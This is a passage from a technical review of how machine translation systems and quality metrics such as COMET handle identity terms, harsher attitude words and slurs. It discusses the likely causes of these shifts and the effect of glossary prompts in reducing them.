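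Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested polarity errors directly in *DEMETR*. They took translations into English from ten languages and introduced one error at a time, such as changing "pain" to "pleasure" or "recommended" to "didn't recommend". They classed both kinds of error as critical, along with wrong names, numbers and pronouns. COMET scored the damaged version lower for 96% of the critical errors, compared with 80% for BLEU and 84% for COMET-QE, an older reference-free metric from the same family as CometKiwi. COMET-QE also failed to detect the "pleasure" error.

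In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) got similar results with a version of COMET they trained themselves, which ranked 95.8% of the critical pairs correctly. Giving the model information about which pieces of the output matched the reference raised this to 96.5%.

COMET is therefore not blind to serious errors. But ranking two versions correctly requires only that the worse one scores slightly lower. To measure the size of the fall, Karpinska and colleagues compared it with the fall caused by deleting the whole translation:

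sensitivity = (original score − score with the error) / (original score − score of an empty translation)

COMET-QE had a sensitivity of 0.16 to negating a sentence, but 0.46 to 0.72 to repeating its last word, depending on the number of repeats, even though repetition leaves the meaning clear. The reference-based COMET was also more sensitive to repeated words than to an added word that changed the meaning, as when "plants" became "power plants". A system that reverses someone's meaning could therefore score higher than one that repeats words.

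Training can make a metric more sensitive to polarity. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, trained a small version of BLEURT, another learned metric, on thousands of sentence pairs rated 0 for a negation and 1 for a paraphrase. On the DEMETR sentences, their version had a sensitivity of 0.38 to opposites and 0.93 to negation, compared with 0.09 and 0.15 for the standard BLEURT. However, it was much less sensitive to wrong pronouns and shuffled words. The two versions had different base models, so the extra training may not explain every difference.

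*ACES* (2022), a collection of test sentences for 68 kinds of translation error, includes a harder polarity test. For the reference "I hated every bit of school!", the metric must score "loathed" above "loved", although neither word appears in the reference. In a second round of tests a year later, *ACES* (2023) found that even metrics that had improved overall had not improved consistently across the main error categories. A newer metric's higher overall score is therefore weak evidence that it handles opposites better.

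All these tests use plain reversals, such as "loved" for "hated". Replacing "shrewd" with "sly" is a smaller change, because both words describe someone clever and only the attitude differs. A metric that barely penalises reversals will probably penalise a change in attitude even less, but this is an inference. Published tests of polarity errors on the newest metrics, or on language models used as judges, are hard to find.

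### When the reference has the harsher word

For an ambiguous attitude word, the score also depends on which meaning the human translator chose. AmbGIMT reuses one human translation for all 14 identities, so every reference has the same Chinese word for "cunning", whether it means "shrewd" or "sly". A system loses points for choosing the other meaning, so if the reference word means "sly", a shift from "shrewd" to the harsher "sly" can raise the system's score.

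COMET takes the source as input and could use it to identify both translations as acceptable. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, tested how much it uses the source. For 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions, they replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence.

| Metric | Effect of a wrong source | Effect of a wrong reference | Ratio |
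|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.042 | 0.435 | 10.4 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.408 | 0.610 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 9.24 | 12.36 | 1.3 |

A wrong reference lowered COMET's score ten times as much as a wrong source did, even though the translation in the wrong-reference case was still correct for its source. XCOMET and MetricX, two newer metrics, relied much more on the source. For translations out of English, MetricX weighted the source and the reference about equally. Each metric measures the loss in quality on its own scale, so only the ratios can be compared across metrics.

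COMET depended mainly on the reference translation in every language direction Gain and colleagues tested, though they did not test English-to-Chinese. If the same is true for the AmbGIMT benchmark, its COMET scores mostly measure agreement with one translator's choice of words. Harsher translations would lower the score for some sentences and raise it for others, and these effects would partly cancel out.

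Language models used to judge translations may have a similar problem. Gain and colleagues cite earlier work in which seeing a reference translation consistently helped the models, while seeing the source text sometimes didn't help or made their judgements worse.

### COMET scores in AmbGIMT

Some COMET scores in AmbGIMT differ greatly between identities. They would hardly differ if COMET responded only to attitude words. The table gives the scores for some of the identities, multiplied by 100. The four open models are Llama 2, Mistral, MiniCPM and NLLB-200.

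| Person in the sentence | Average of the four open models | Llama-2-7b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 82.1 | 80.4 | 88.7 |
| The woman | 81.3 | 79.9 | 88.2 |
| The lesbian | 76.5 | 75.2 | 87.3 |
| The bisexual | 76.5 | 65.4 | 88.8 |
| The trans woman | 76.1 | 77.2 | 87.3 |
| The gay | 72.4 | 60.2 | 84.8 |
| The cisgender | 69.8 | 64.2 | 84.5 |
| The intersex | 69.2 | 55.5 | 81.5 |
| The androgynous | 65.0 | 59.7 | 74.1 |

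The open models' scores come from the authentic sentences, but GPT-4o's may not, so its column is best read separately. The lowest scores belong mostly to rare words, or to adjectives that the benchmark uses awkwardly as nouns. The results do not follow the pattern that prejudice would produce. "The cisgender", a majority label, scored lower than "the gay" and "the lesbian", and GPT-4o's score for "the bisexual" was the highest for any of the 14 settings.

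The largest drops in score are also too big for a single harsher adjective to explain. Zouhar and colleagues ran the same version of COMET on English-to-Chinese translations of news and other general text. A good commercial system scored 86, fluent Chinese sentences unrelated to the source scored 43, and empty lines scored 39, so the usable part of the scale starts at around 40. Llama 2's drop from 80.4 for "the man" to 55.5 for "the intersex" is about two-thirds of the way down to the score for unrelated sentences. The comparison is rough because the test sentences were different, but it suggests that many of the translations failed badly.

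Chen and colleagues found that the models often skipped the identity term when given a plain prompt. When the prompt supplied the correct Chinese term for each identity, the standard deviation of COMET scores across identities fell by 34% to 48%, depending on the model. The identity term itself therefore seems to cause much of the difference in scores. They do not report how many translations skipped the term, left it in English or failed in some other way, so the cause of the rest is unclear.

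Omitting an identity term is still harmful, because it removes a fact about the person that the author chose to mention. But a system can omit the word "lesbian" and still describe the woman kindly, and it can also call her sly after translating the word perfectly. Comparing the COMET gap with the shift bias rate shows that omitted terms and negative attitude shifts are only loosely connected. The gap is the average COMET score for "the man" and "the woman" minus the average for the eleven labelled identities, calculated here from the published scores.

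| Model | COMET gap (points) | Shift bias rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 12.3 | 5.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.5 | −0.71 |
| MiniCPM-2B | 6.3 | 2.89 |
| NLLB-200-3.3B | 5.4 | 3.42 |

Llama 2 has the highest value on both measures. NLLB-200 has the smallest COMET gap but the second-highest shift bias rate, so a developer who chose the model with the most even COMET scores would get a larger measured attitude problem than with MiniCPM. Mistral's attitude result is unreliable because the model copied so many English words, and four models are too few to estimate a correlation. The table shows only that neither measure reliably predicts the other.

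Two quality metrics can give different results for the same translations. Mistral's COMET score fell from 81.8 for "the person" to 52.9 for "the androgynous", while its BLEU score hardly changed, from 20.6 to 20.0. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues removed correctly translated identity terms before calculating BLEU but don't report doing so for COMET.

*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* reports no correlation between added toxicity and chrF, a metric that counts the runs of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. This is another reason not to use a general quality score to test for insults, although the correlation was measured across languages rather than identities.

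### A higher average with a wider gap

Chen and colleagues also tried adding the sentence "You are a translation without gender bias and LGBTQA+ friendly" to the models' prompt. For Llama 2, they published both quality and attitude scores.

| Llama-2-7b | Plain prompt | Told to be unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Mean COMET | 71.00 | 72.19 |
| Spread of COMET across identities | 8.10 | 8.83 |
| Average EAS, man and woman | 0.251 | 0.324 |
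| Average EAS, labelled identities | 0.162 | 0.186 |
| Shift bias rate (points) | 5.03 | 6.49 |

With the instruction, the gap in average attitude scores (EAS) between the two groups grew from 0.089 to 0.139, and the shift bias rate rose too. The EAS rose for both groups, so the model's wording became kinder overall, but it rose by 0.073 for men and women and by only 0.024 for the labelled identities. The instruction looks helpful if judged only by the mean COMET score, which doesn't reflect the wider gap or the increased spread of COMET scores.

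The shift bias rate rose by about 1.5 points, which could be due to chance with only 538 sentences per identity, so this does not prove that the instruction made Llama 2 more biased. Llama 2's baseline scores also differ slightly within the paper, averaging 71.00 with a spread of 8.10 in this comparison but 70.42 with a spread of 8.54 in the main results. The mean and the spread rise from either baseline.

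For the other two models that took the instruction, the paper gives only quality scores. MiniCPM's mean score rose from 80.99 to 82.00 and the spread of its scores fell slightly, while Mistral's scores barely changed. These scores don't show whether either model's translations became more or less negative towards any group.

In the published results, COMET scores differ between identities, and one model's mean score rose while its measured attitude gap widened. The claim that COMET overlooks harsher wording in AmbGIMT is an inference from these results and from the tests on other texts. To test it directly, someone could replace only the attitude word in the benchmark's human translations with a harsher or kinder one and measure how much the score changes.

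### Bias in the metrics themselves

A metric may also score equally good translations differently because of the person they describe. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, tested several quality-estimation metrics for gender bias of this kind. They used English sentences that do not reveal a person's gender, each with a feminine and a masculine translation that were otherwise the same. An unbiased metric would score the two translations equally, so the ratio of their scores would be 1.

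The 2022 version of CometKiwi gave feminine translations 97.8% to 99.4% of the masculine score in six languages. A larger version from 2023 gave them only 90.3% in French. Jang and colleagues also tested GEMBA-MQM, which uses a language model (here GPT-4.1-mini) to find errors in a translation. It gave feminine translations 96.6% to 97.5% of the masculine score, further from equality than the 2022 CometKiwi in every language. Yet its scores agreed with human ratings of general quality much better than CometKiwi's did, so good agreement with people on ordinary text is not evidence that a metric is fair.

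When the English sentence reveals the gender, the metric should give a higher score to the translation that matches it. The 2022 CometKiwi did so in 99% of cases for German and 95% for Arabic, but in only 55% for Hindi, which is little better than chance. Jang and colleagues credit Zaranis and colleagues (2025) with identifying both this failure to follow an explicit gender and the tendency to score masculine wording higher.

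Their remedy, FairQE, has a language model write versions of the translation with the gender changed and checks how much the metric's score moves. The further it moves, the more weight FairQE gives to a separate score from the language model. If B is five times the measured bias, the language model's share of the final score is

w = B / (1 + B)

If changing the gender moves the score by 0.05, for instance, B is 0.25 and the language model's score counts for 20% of the result. This method raised CometKiwi's accuracy in Hindi from 55% to 74% and moved the ratio of feminine to masculine scores closer to 1 in all six languages. It covers only gender, and it depends on a language model that may have its own biases.

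The same version of CometKiwi also scored gender-neutral translations about 3% lower than gendered ones in German, Spanish and Italian. This affects AmbGIMT, because Chen and colleagues used that version to extend their quality test to German, French and Russian, for which they had no reference translations. They found average spreads across identities of 6.0 to 8.3 points in the four target languages and concluded that the bias was widespread. But seven of the eleven labelled identities are paired with "they", which may lead to more neutral translations. A 3% penalty on a score of 80 is 2.4 points, which could account for part of a small spread, such as NLLB-200's 4.0 points in German, but not for Llama 2's 13.7 points in Russian.

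An unusual identity term in the source could also affect the score, regardless of translation quality. Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET gives different scores to empty translations of different sentences, though all are equally useless. A tester can measure this effect in AmbGIMT by scoring an empty line against each of the 14 versions of a source sentence. Running CometKiwi on the benchmark's human translations is a stronger check. If the human translation about "the genderqueer" scores well below the one about "the man", the problem is in the metric or the benchmark's wording, not the translation system.

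None of these studies tested whether metrics penalise accurate translations about gay, disabled or Palestinian people. The gender results suggest that some metrics may, and the check with human translations would work for any of these groups.

### How to report quality scores

A report on a system should give the quality score for each identity separately, next to the score for a matched majority label, such as "the straight man" for "the gay man". It can then give the mean, the spread and the lowest-scoring identity. The spread alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the system does worst on sentences about lesbians or about men.

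It also helps to calculate each score twice, first with the identity terms in place and then with a neutral term replacing them in both the output and the reference. If the gap between identities disappears in the second calculation, the system was mistranslating or skipping the identity term. If it remains, the problem lies elsewhere in the sentence, and someone should read the translations to find it.

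Zouhar and colleagues advise giving a score of zero to translations that are empty or in the wrong language, since COMET can give both surprisingly high scores. A report that compares identities should also state how many of these failures occurred for each identity. Otherwise, readers could mistake the effect of a few zeros on the average score for slightly worse wording in every sentence.

The report should also give the metric's name and version. Zouhar and colleagues scored the same English-to-Chinese translations with two versions of the COMET software and got 0.911 and 0.862. The difference of almost five points is close to the score gap between "the woman" and "the lesbian" in AmbGIMT. Scores for different target languages are not comparable either, because the human ratings used to train COMET were much higher for some languages than for others.

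Each quality score should appear beside a measure of attitude for the same translations and groups, such as the shift bias rate, with the four percentages behind it, or the share of translations that bilingual readers marked as harsher than the source. After a change to the system, the report should show both measures from before and after the change, so readers can see whether a higher COMET score came with kinder wording for every group.

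## Finding out where the negative wording comes from

A test can show that a system describes one group more harshly without showing why, and the right fix depends on the cause. Giving the system the correct Chinese word for "genderqueer" leaves any slur in its training data, and removing that slur will not help if the system has learned to associate "lesbian" with unkind words. Research points to five possible causes, and more than one can affect the same sentence.

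### Harsh words that a system associates with a group

Models learn which words tend to occur together. If hostile words often appear near "transgender" in the training text, the term can make a hostile translation of a neighbouring word more probable, even when nothing else in the sentence supports that translation.

Take "gruff", which MiniCPM translated as "hoarse" for a man and "brutish" for a transgender person. In an invented version of this case, the system gives "hoarse" 55% and "brutish" 45% when the sentence is about a man. Now suppose that "transgender" makes "brutish" 1.5 times as likely relative to "hoarse". The odds become

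"hoarse" : "brutish" = 55 : (45 × 1.5) = 55 : 67.5

or about 45% to 55%. The probabilities have swapped, so the system now writes "brutish". If a harsh translation starts at only 2%, as it might for "wonderful", the same factor raises it to about 3% and the output stays the same. This would explain why nearly all the changes of direction in AmbGIMT's preliminary run involved ambiguous words. But anything else that nudged the probabilities would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone is not evidence of a learned association.

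Chen and colleagues looked for associations more directly by listing the words distinctive of each identity in Mistral's translations. The list for men included "tall", "mature" and "determined". "Cold" appeared for most of the labelled identities, and "radical" appeared for transgender people, trans women and gay people. The paper links both words to earlier research on how people perceive non-binary people.

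The lists are weak evidence, even apart from Mistral's unreliability. They give no counts, so a reader cannot tell how often a word such as "cold" occurred. Some entries also seem to be parts of the label itself. The list for lesbians contains "woman", "queer", "cool" and "children". The Chinese word for "queer", *kù'ér*, consists of the characters for "cool" and "child".

Stories that models write in English give better evidence that they associate queer people with particular subjects. In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) gave four models everyday situations, such as a visit to the doctor or a talk with a landlord, and changed only the identity of one person. The models were much larger than those in AmbGIMT and included gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. In one example, the cisgender man played by Gemma 3 chatted about holiday plans with ageing parents,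 while the gay man it played complained that the family did not understand. In the medical conversations, queer patients disproportionately discussed sexual health or gender transition, while other patients had a wider range of complaints.

The researchers removed the identity terms from the stories and trained a simple classifier to identify which kind of person each story was about. It recognised the stories about queer people more often than the others in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and situation. The researchers also compared the mix of topics, using stories about people whom the prompt explicitly labelled as not queer, such as "cis man", as a control. The topics for queer people differed significantly from those for this group too, so an unusual label cannot explain the whole difference.

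The study shows that recent models connect queer identities with trouble and conflict, although a story about family conflict is not an insult. This sort of connection could lead a model to choose "brutish" over "gruff" when translating, but the study does not show that this happens, because none of these models was translating.

A related method measures the probability a model assigns to a stereotype. Beuk and Spanakis (2026), in *WinoQueer-NL*, adapted WinoQueer, an English benchmark of stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, into 42,906 pairs of Dutch sentences. One sentence might say that Daan is gay and confused, the other that Daan is straight and confused. For each sentence, they added up the log-probabilities of the words it shares with the other sentence in the pair, then recorded which sentence scored higher. An unbiased model would score the stereotype higher in 50% of pairs.

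On average, 13 models chose the stereotype in 79% of pairs about non-binary people and 74% of pairs about transgender people, but only 37% of pairs about gay people. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters chose it in 96% of pairs about non-binary people and 6% of pairs about gay people. If these scores measured hostility, Llama would be strongly biased against non-binary people and strongly in favour of gay people, which seems unlikely.

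The choice of comparison terms is another possible explanation. Beuk and Spanakis compared "gay" with "hetero", but they compared "transgender" and "non-binary" with "cis", a much less familiar word. The two identities with the highest scores are the only two whose counterpart was always "cis" or "cisgender". They acknowledge that their method cannot fully remove the effect of how common a term is, because the probability of the shared words still depends on it. They also found almost no relationship between how offensive people judged a stereotype to be and how strongly the models preferred it.

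The best evidence from translation itself concerns couples. *Whose wife is it anyway?* tested Google, Amazon and Microsoft's translation systems on sentences such as the Spanish for "The lawyer kissed her wife". The noun shows that the lawyer is a woman, but the possessive *su* can mean "his" or "her", so the system has to take the gender from the noun. The researchers combined 100 occupations, five situations and six words for a partner to make up to 3,000 sentences each in Spanish, French and Italian. They counted an English translation as correct if its pronoun matched the gender of the first person mentioned.

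Amazon's system did best, with correct results for 100% of the sentences about different-gender couples and 51% of those about same-gender couples. Across the three systems, accuracy for same-gender couples was 15% when the first person was a judge and 66% when the person was an athlete. The researchers suggest that the systems produced "his wife" because it is more likely in English, even though it was less faithful to the source. They did not measure those probabilities, but their finding that the odds of a correct pronoun were about 20 times lower with "husband" or "wife" than with "fiancé" or "fiancée" fits this explanation well. Although "wife" is a more ordinary word than "fiancée", it is probably also more strongly associated with "his".

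These pronoun errors express no hostility, but they show that what a system has learned about a group can override the source text. Such learning should influence the choice of an attitude word more easily than the choice of a pronoun, because the source text allows more than one translation of the attitude word.

If association is causing a shift, the system will usually translate the identity term correctly and produce a fluent sentence in which the harsher word is a defensible translation. The shift will appear for "the gay man" but not for "the straight man", and it will persist when the sentence is reworded. It should also follow the stereotypes of each group, so some of the words translated more harshly for lesbians should differ from those for disabled people.

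### Identity terms that a system translates badly

A system's training data may contain too few examples of an identity term for the system to translate it, or may use the word mainly in another sense. The system may then omit the term, leave it in English or translate it with the wrong meaning.

For *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, Morch and Braun (2026) used Google Translate to translate WinoQueer's 45,540 sentence pairs into German, and it often chose the wrong meaning. It translated "queer" as *seltsam* ("strange") roughly 8,000 times and "straight" as *gerade*, which describes a line or a direction, roughly 10,000 times. They had to change 29,274 translations, or 64%, but this is not an error rate because it includes sentences in which they replaced English names with German ones.

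The system made the same kind of mistake with "queer" and "straight", giving each word the wrong meaning. Calling queer people "strange" is an insult, while calling straight people "not bent" is only nonsense. A count of negative words would therefore show a bias against queer people, even though a count of wrong meanings would be slightly higher for "straight".

Pronouns can cause similar problems. *What about em?* found that gender-neutral pronouns often led to grammar and meaning errors in three commercial systems. AmbGIMT uses "they" for most of its labelled identities, so some of the harsher words may result from errors in interpreting the sentence.

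It is less obvious why failing to process "genderqueer" correctly would make a system translate "cunning" more harshly. One possible reason is that the system then defaults to the more common meaning of an ambiguous word, which was usually the negative one for the words that Si and colleagues tested. Another is that models may represent rare words as more similar to negative words.

The evidence for this second reason comes from word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained embeddings on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and measured how much closer Black names were than white names to unpleasant words. This difference correlated at 0.23 with residents' scores on a test of implicit racial bias, and appeared to measure local prejudice.

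But once the researchers accounted for how often Black names appeared in each area's tweets, the association fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and the embeddings grouped rare words with negative words, so the names seemed to have worse associations where they were rarer. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports a related experiment in which changing only how often words occurred, while keeping the underlying pattern of which words occurred together, substantially changed the measured gender, ethnic and class bias. In one type of embedding, every word seemed to lean female once "he" was rare enough.

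Both studies used older embeddings, which represent a word with the same numbers in every sentence. Nobody seems to have checked whether rare identity terms shift neighbouring words towards negative meanings in a modern translation system.

Several results described earlier fit this explanation. NLLB-200 added insults more often to sentences with nonsense words than to those about any real group. "Cisgender" had some of the lowest quality scores in AmbGIMT, although cisgender people are not a minority. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* reports that "foreign-born", "US-born" and "American-born" often led to toxic translations. The paper suggests xenophobia, but that would not readily explain the results for "US-born" and "American-born". The nonsense word "doff" had an especially high rate of toxic translations in the model with 3.3 billion parameters but not in the one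 with 600 million. The researchers suggest that the larger model was better at inferring what slang a misspelled word might stand for.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave Llama 2 a glossary with the Chinese translation of each identity label, including "cisgender" but not "man" or "woman". The glossary contained no advice about tone, yet the shift bias rate fell from 5.03 to −0.34 points, so the gap disappeared. Telling the model to be unbiased had not reduced the gap at all. If hostility towards the groups had caused it, a vocabulary list should not have eliminated it.

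The result is less decisive than it looks, because the average EAS also rose from 0.251 to 0.323 for men and women, whose labels were not in the glossary. A longer prompt may therefore have made all the wording kinder. The score for the identities in the glossary rose further, from 0.162 to 0.342, and the extra rise is probably an effect of the glossary itself. Supplying a term may also weaken an association. If Llama 2 had been using an old or disparaging Chinese word for a group, the neutral word in the glossary could have made the surrounding words kinder. The paper gives attitude scores with the glossary for only one model.

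Unfamiliar terms cannot fully explain the negative wording. The test of same-gender couples used ordinary words like "lawyer" and "wife", and the systems did worse with "wife" than with the less common "fiancée". The stories by recent models differed between gay men and "cis men", though both groups were given a label. NLLB-200 also translated "gay" and "lesbian" as anti-gay slurs, so it must have connected the English words with the right group.

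If this is the cause, the system will skip, copy or mistranslate many of the identity terms, and the surrounding sentence will often be clumsy. The wording will also turn harsher for unusual labels that carry no stigma, and a glossary will remove most of the difference.

### Slurs and mismatched pairs in the training data

If the training data pairs a neutral English sentence with a translation that contains an insult, the system learns the insult as a possible translation. The insult may come from a hostile human translator or from software that wrongly matched two unrelated sentences.

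Google has blamed existing translations more than once. It did so over the anti-gay slurs in 2015, CBS News reported. In June 2019, a Google employee replying to a user's complaint again said that the service relied on patterns in millions of existing translations and could turn a negative into a positive (Google, 2019). The user objected that this only described how the software works in general. That is a fair criticism of both statements, since neither identifies the faulty translations.

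Nobody can check such collections by hand. According to *No Language Left Behind*, the final training set for NLLB-200 had more than 18 billion sentence pairs. It included existing translations, pairs that software had "mined" by finding sentences with apparently similar meanings, and pairs in which a machine had translated one side.

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) traced some insults to their origin. Its researchers looked for "hallucinations", or output detached from the source, in M2M, an older family of translation models. Toxic hallucinations occurred mainly in translations from English into languages with little training data. In Tamil, more than one in eight hallucinations contained toxic text. Different source sentences often led to nearly the same toxic output, even in different models. When the researchers searched the web text that developers had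 used to make the training data, they found translations that matched the toxic output exactly. A smaller model trained to imitate M2M produced the same toxic text.

The strongest evidence comes from retraining systems on filtered data. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* trained small systems to translate from English into eight languages or scripts, then retrained them after removing every training pair in which one side had more listed toxic words than the other. The number of toxic words detected in the output fell by between 81% and 100%, depending on the language, and the total fell from 17,080 to 1,853.

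This experiment changed the suspected cause and measured the effect, rather than only finding a correlation. A milder filter, which removed only pairs that differed by more than one toxic word, reduced the total by just 18% and raised the count for three of the eight languages. Pairs with a single extra toxic word therefore seem to cause most of the problem.

The French results are less clear. The unfiltered French system had a much lower quality score than the filtered ones, so part of the improvement may reflect this difference in overall quality. After the researchers removed every pair with a listed toxic word on either side, the French system still produced 1,182 toxic words. Translation systems build words from smaller pieces, so a system can in principle write a word it has never seen whole, and cleaning the data may not be enough.

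The filter also used lists of slurs and insults. Nobody has run a similar experiment on sentence pairs with "cunning" on one side and the Chinese word for "sly" on the other. Such pairs would be much harder to find because most of them are correct translations.

An insult that a model learned from its training data tends to turn up in translations of unrelated sentences, and in the output of other models trained on the same text. Developers can search the training data for the word. Outside testers usually can't do this, but they can check whether several systems make the same mistake.

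### Output that departs from the source

*Source contribution* is an estimate of how much a word of the translation depends on the source sentence rather than on the words already translated. The tool ALTI+ calculates it by tracking how strongly each source word and each earlier word of the translation influences the next word through all the layers of the model. For example, if the source word "lesbian" accounts for 25% of the influence on an output word and the rest of the source sentence for 15%, the source contribution is 40%, and the other 60% comes from the translation so far.

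When the source contribution is low, the system is relying mostly on the words it has already generated, and it may add something that isn't in the source. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* gives an example in which the French translation of "I love being chubby" contains a word for "fat", followed by a vulgar word that corresponds to nothing in the English. In another example, the system mistranslated "gangly" as a Catalan insult, and the source contribution was higher.

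The researchers treated anything below 40% as low and compared the toxic and non-toxic translations of HolisticBias descriptors, the words that name a group.

| Translated descriptors | Average source contribution | Share above 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 40.1% | 45.6% |
| Not toxic | 40.7% | 54.8% |

Many of the toxic words were probably mistranslations, since 45.6% of them had a high source contribution. A low source contribution was only about 1.2 times as common among toxic words (54.4%) as among harmless ones (45.2%), so it isn't enough to show that the remaining toxic words were hallucinations.

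The median source contribution of toxic and non-toxic translations differed significantly in 84% of the languages with any toxicity. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because even a tiny difference can be significant with so many sentences, and the test did not show which group had the lower value. When the researchers tested specifically whether low source contributions were more common among toxic translations, they found this in 59% of the languages. They concluded that source contribution "may play some small role".

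They combined it with a measure of instability. HolisticBias puts each descriptor into the same template with 30 different nouns, so a stable system should translate "disabled" in much the same way in "disabled parent" and "disabled friend". The measure, called Gini impurity, uses the share of the 30 sentences in which each translation occurs:

G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

G is 0 if the system always uses the same word, 0.5 if it uses two words equally often, and 0.9 if it uses ten words three times each.

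The researchers flagged translations with a source contribution below 40% and a G above 0.9, which requires at least eleven different translations of one descriptor. These thresholds flagged 11.0% of all translations and caught 22.3% of the toxic ones, about twice as many as flagging at random. They worked equally well on 20 languages the researchers had set aside. But a tester would find only about six toxic descriptors in every 1,000 flagged translations (0.60%), compared with three in every 1,000 translations overall (0.30%).

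The flag will miss some of the worst faults. A system that translates "queer" as the same slur in every sentence is stable, so its G is 0. The researchers recommend the flag for explaining toxicity rather than detecting it.

Hallucinations, in which the translation departs from the source, matter most in languages with little training data. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, the M2M models hallucinated in an average of 11% to 15% of translations to or from such languages, but in at most 0.025% for languages with plentiful data. The larger models hallucinated less often, but did not necessarily produce fewer toxic hallucinations. This is probably because hallucination combines with faulty training data. When a model stops following the source, it still produces text, and sometimes that text is a toxic sentence from its training data.

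ALTI+ needs access to the model's internals, so testers cannot use it on most commercial products. They can still change an unrelated noun or ask for several translations of the same sentence. If the insult appears in only one of 20 attempts, it is more likely due to chance than to a fixed association. The word "terrorists" in the Instagram translations had no counterpart in the source, which is consistent with a hallucination, but a learned association with "Palestinian" could also have produced it.

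### Languages without an equally neutral word

Sometimes the target language causes the difference. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give the example of a system that translates "foreigner" into Japanese as the less friendly *gaijin*. But Japanese also has *gaikokujin*, a longer and more formal word that most people consider neutral. A system may use *gaijin* because it is common in the training text, in which case the cause is the data. Some terms do lack an equivalent in the target language. When Beuk and Spanakis adapted WinoQueer, they dropped the insults "groomers" and "snowflakes" because they found no natural Dutch equivalent. For newer identity terms, the only options may be a borrowed English word that few readers know and an older word with a medical or insulting tone.

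The studies here contain examples of such gaps but no estimate of how often they cause a negative shift. The easiest check is to ask several members of the group who speak the target language which terms they would accept. If they can name a neutral word, the system should have used it. If they can't, human translations and every machine system will show the same shift. Back-translation won't reveal the shift, because *gaijin* becomes "foreigner" again.

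### Which causes have the best evidence

Mismatched training pairs are the best-supported cause, because most of the insults disappeared when researchers removed those pairs. This evidence covers only slurs and obscenities in small systems. Training data is also a plausible cause of the subtler change from "shrewd" to "sly", but nobody has tested this.

Poor handling of identity terms is the next best-supported explanation. The errors with "queer" and "straight" are clear, and the glossary experiment connects the terms to attitude, although in only one model. Learned association is slightly less well supported as an explanation for harsher attitude words. There is good evidence that models, including recent ones, have such associations, but no study has shown that they change an attitude word in translation while ruling out the label's unfamiliarity as the cause.

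Departure from the source has been measured in more languages than any other cause, but its link with insults is weak and may partly reflect bad training data. Missing neutral words have the least evidence, all of it examples. The order could differ between systems. Hallucinations may matter most for a language like Tamil and hardly at all in a large model translating into French.

Real identity terms make it hard to tell whether negative wording comes from learned associations or from unfamiliarity, because many of the terms that attract hostility are also rare. A developer could solve this by inventing 40 words that resemble no existing slang, giving each a made-up translation, and dividing them at random into four groups of ten. The words would then replace ordinary labels such as "teacher" in the training sentences, with frequency and tone varying by group.

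| How the label appears in training | If unfamiliarity is the cause | If association is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 50 neutral sentences | Harsher | No change |
| 50 hostile sentences | Harsher | Slightly harsher |
| 50,000 neutral sentences | No change | No change |
| 50,000 hostile sentences | No change | Harsher |

The hostile sentences must not contain any of the ambiguous words in the test, or the system could memorise a harsh translation of "cunning". After training, the tester would put all 40 labels into AmbGIMT's sentences and compare the attitude words. The first and last rows of the table matter most, because the two explanations lead to opposite predictions there. If the wording turned harsher in both rows, both causes would be contributing, and the tester could compare the sizes of the two changes to see which was stronger.

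The experiment would not need much computing power with a small system. The Meta team trained each retrained system for at most 12 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, and a single training run could include all 40 labels. Large language models may behave differently, but a developer could add the same sentences to a later stage of their training.

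## Reducing the shift and testing again

A developer who finds a negative shift can change the prompt, the training data, the way the system generates text or the model itself. Adding a short list of translations to the prompt is one of the easiest repairs, and the only one that researchers have shown to remove a gap in attitude words. Most of the evidence for the other repairs concerns slurs and insults, or translation quality in general.

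### Supplying the right terms

Chen and colleagues added a glossary before their usual instruction. It began "There are some keyword translations from English to Chinese" and listed the eleven identity labels with their Chinese equivalents. With the glossary, Llama 2's shift bias rate fell from 5.03 points to −0.34. The standard error of each rate is probably between one and two points, so a fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and −0.34 is indistinguishable from zero.

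This suggests, but does not prove, that Llama 2's wording was harsher largely because it handled the terms badly. Combining the glossary with the instruction to be unbiased changed little, and the rate was −0.74.

Translation quality rose too, and the spread of COMET scores across identities (their standard deviation) shrank:

| Model | Mean COMET, plain prompt | Mean COMET, glossary | Spread, plain prompt | Spread, glossary |
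|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 71.00 | 76.64 | 8.10 | 4.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.93 | 77.53 | 7.63 | 4.45 |
| MiniCPM-2B | 80.99 | 83.22 | 3.73 | 2.46 |

The COMET comparison is partly unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the glossary gives the model part of the correct answer. The comparison of attitudes is fairer because the glossary does not translate "cunning" or any other descriptive word. Even with the identity terms supplied, the spread stayed above four points for Llama 2 and Mistral, so translations were still noticeably worse for some identities than for others.

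A glossary adds a few dozen words to each request and takes some hours of a speaker's time for each language. It can work for any language in which the system follows instructions and speakers can agree on terms. It does not work with NLLB-200, which accepts only a sentence and a target language.

The developer should include a glossary entry only when the source uses the word in that sense. A glossary that always translates "queer" as an identity would mistranslate "a queer noise" in an old novel. In languages with grammatical gender, the entry should also list every form of the word.

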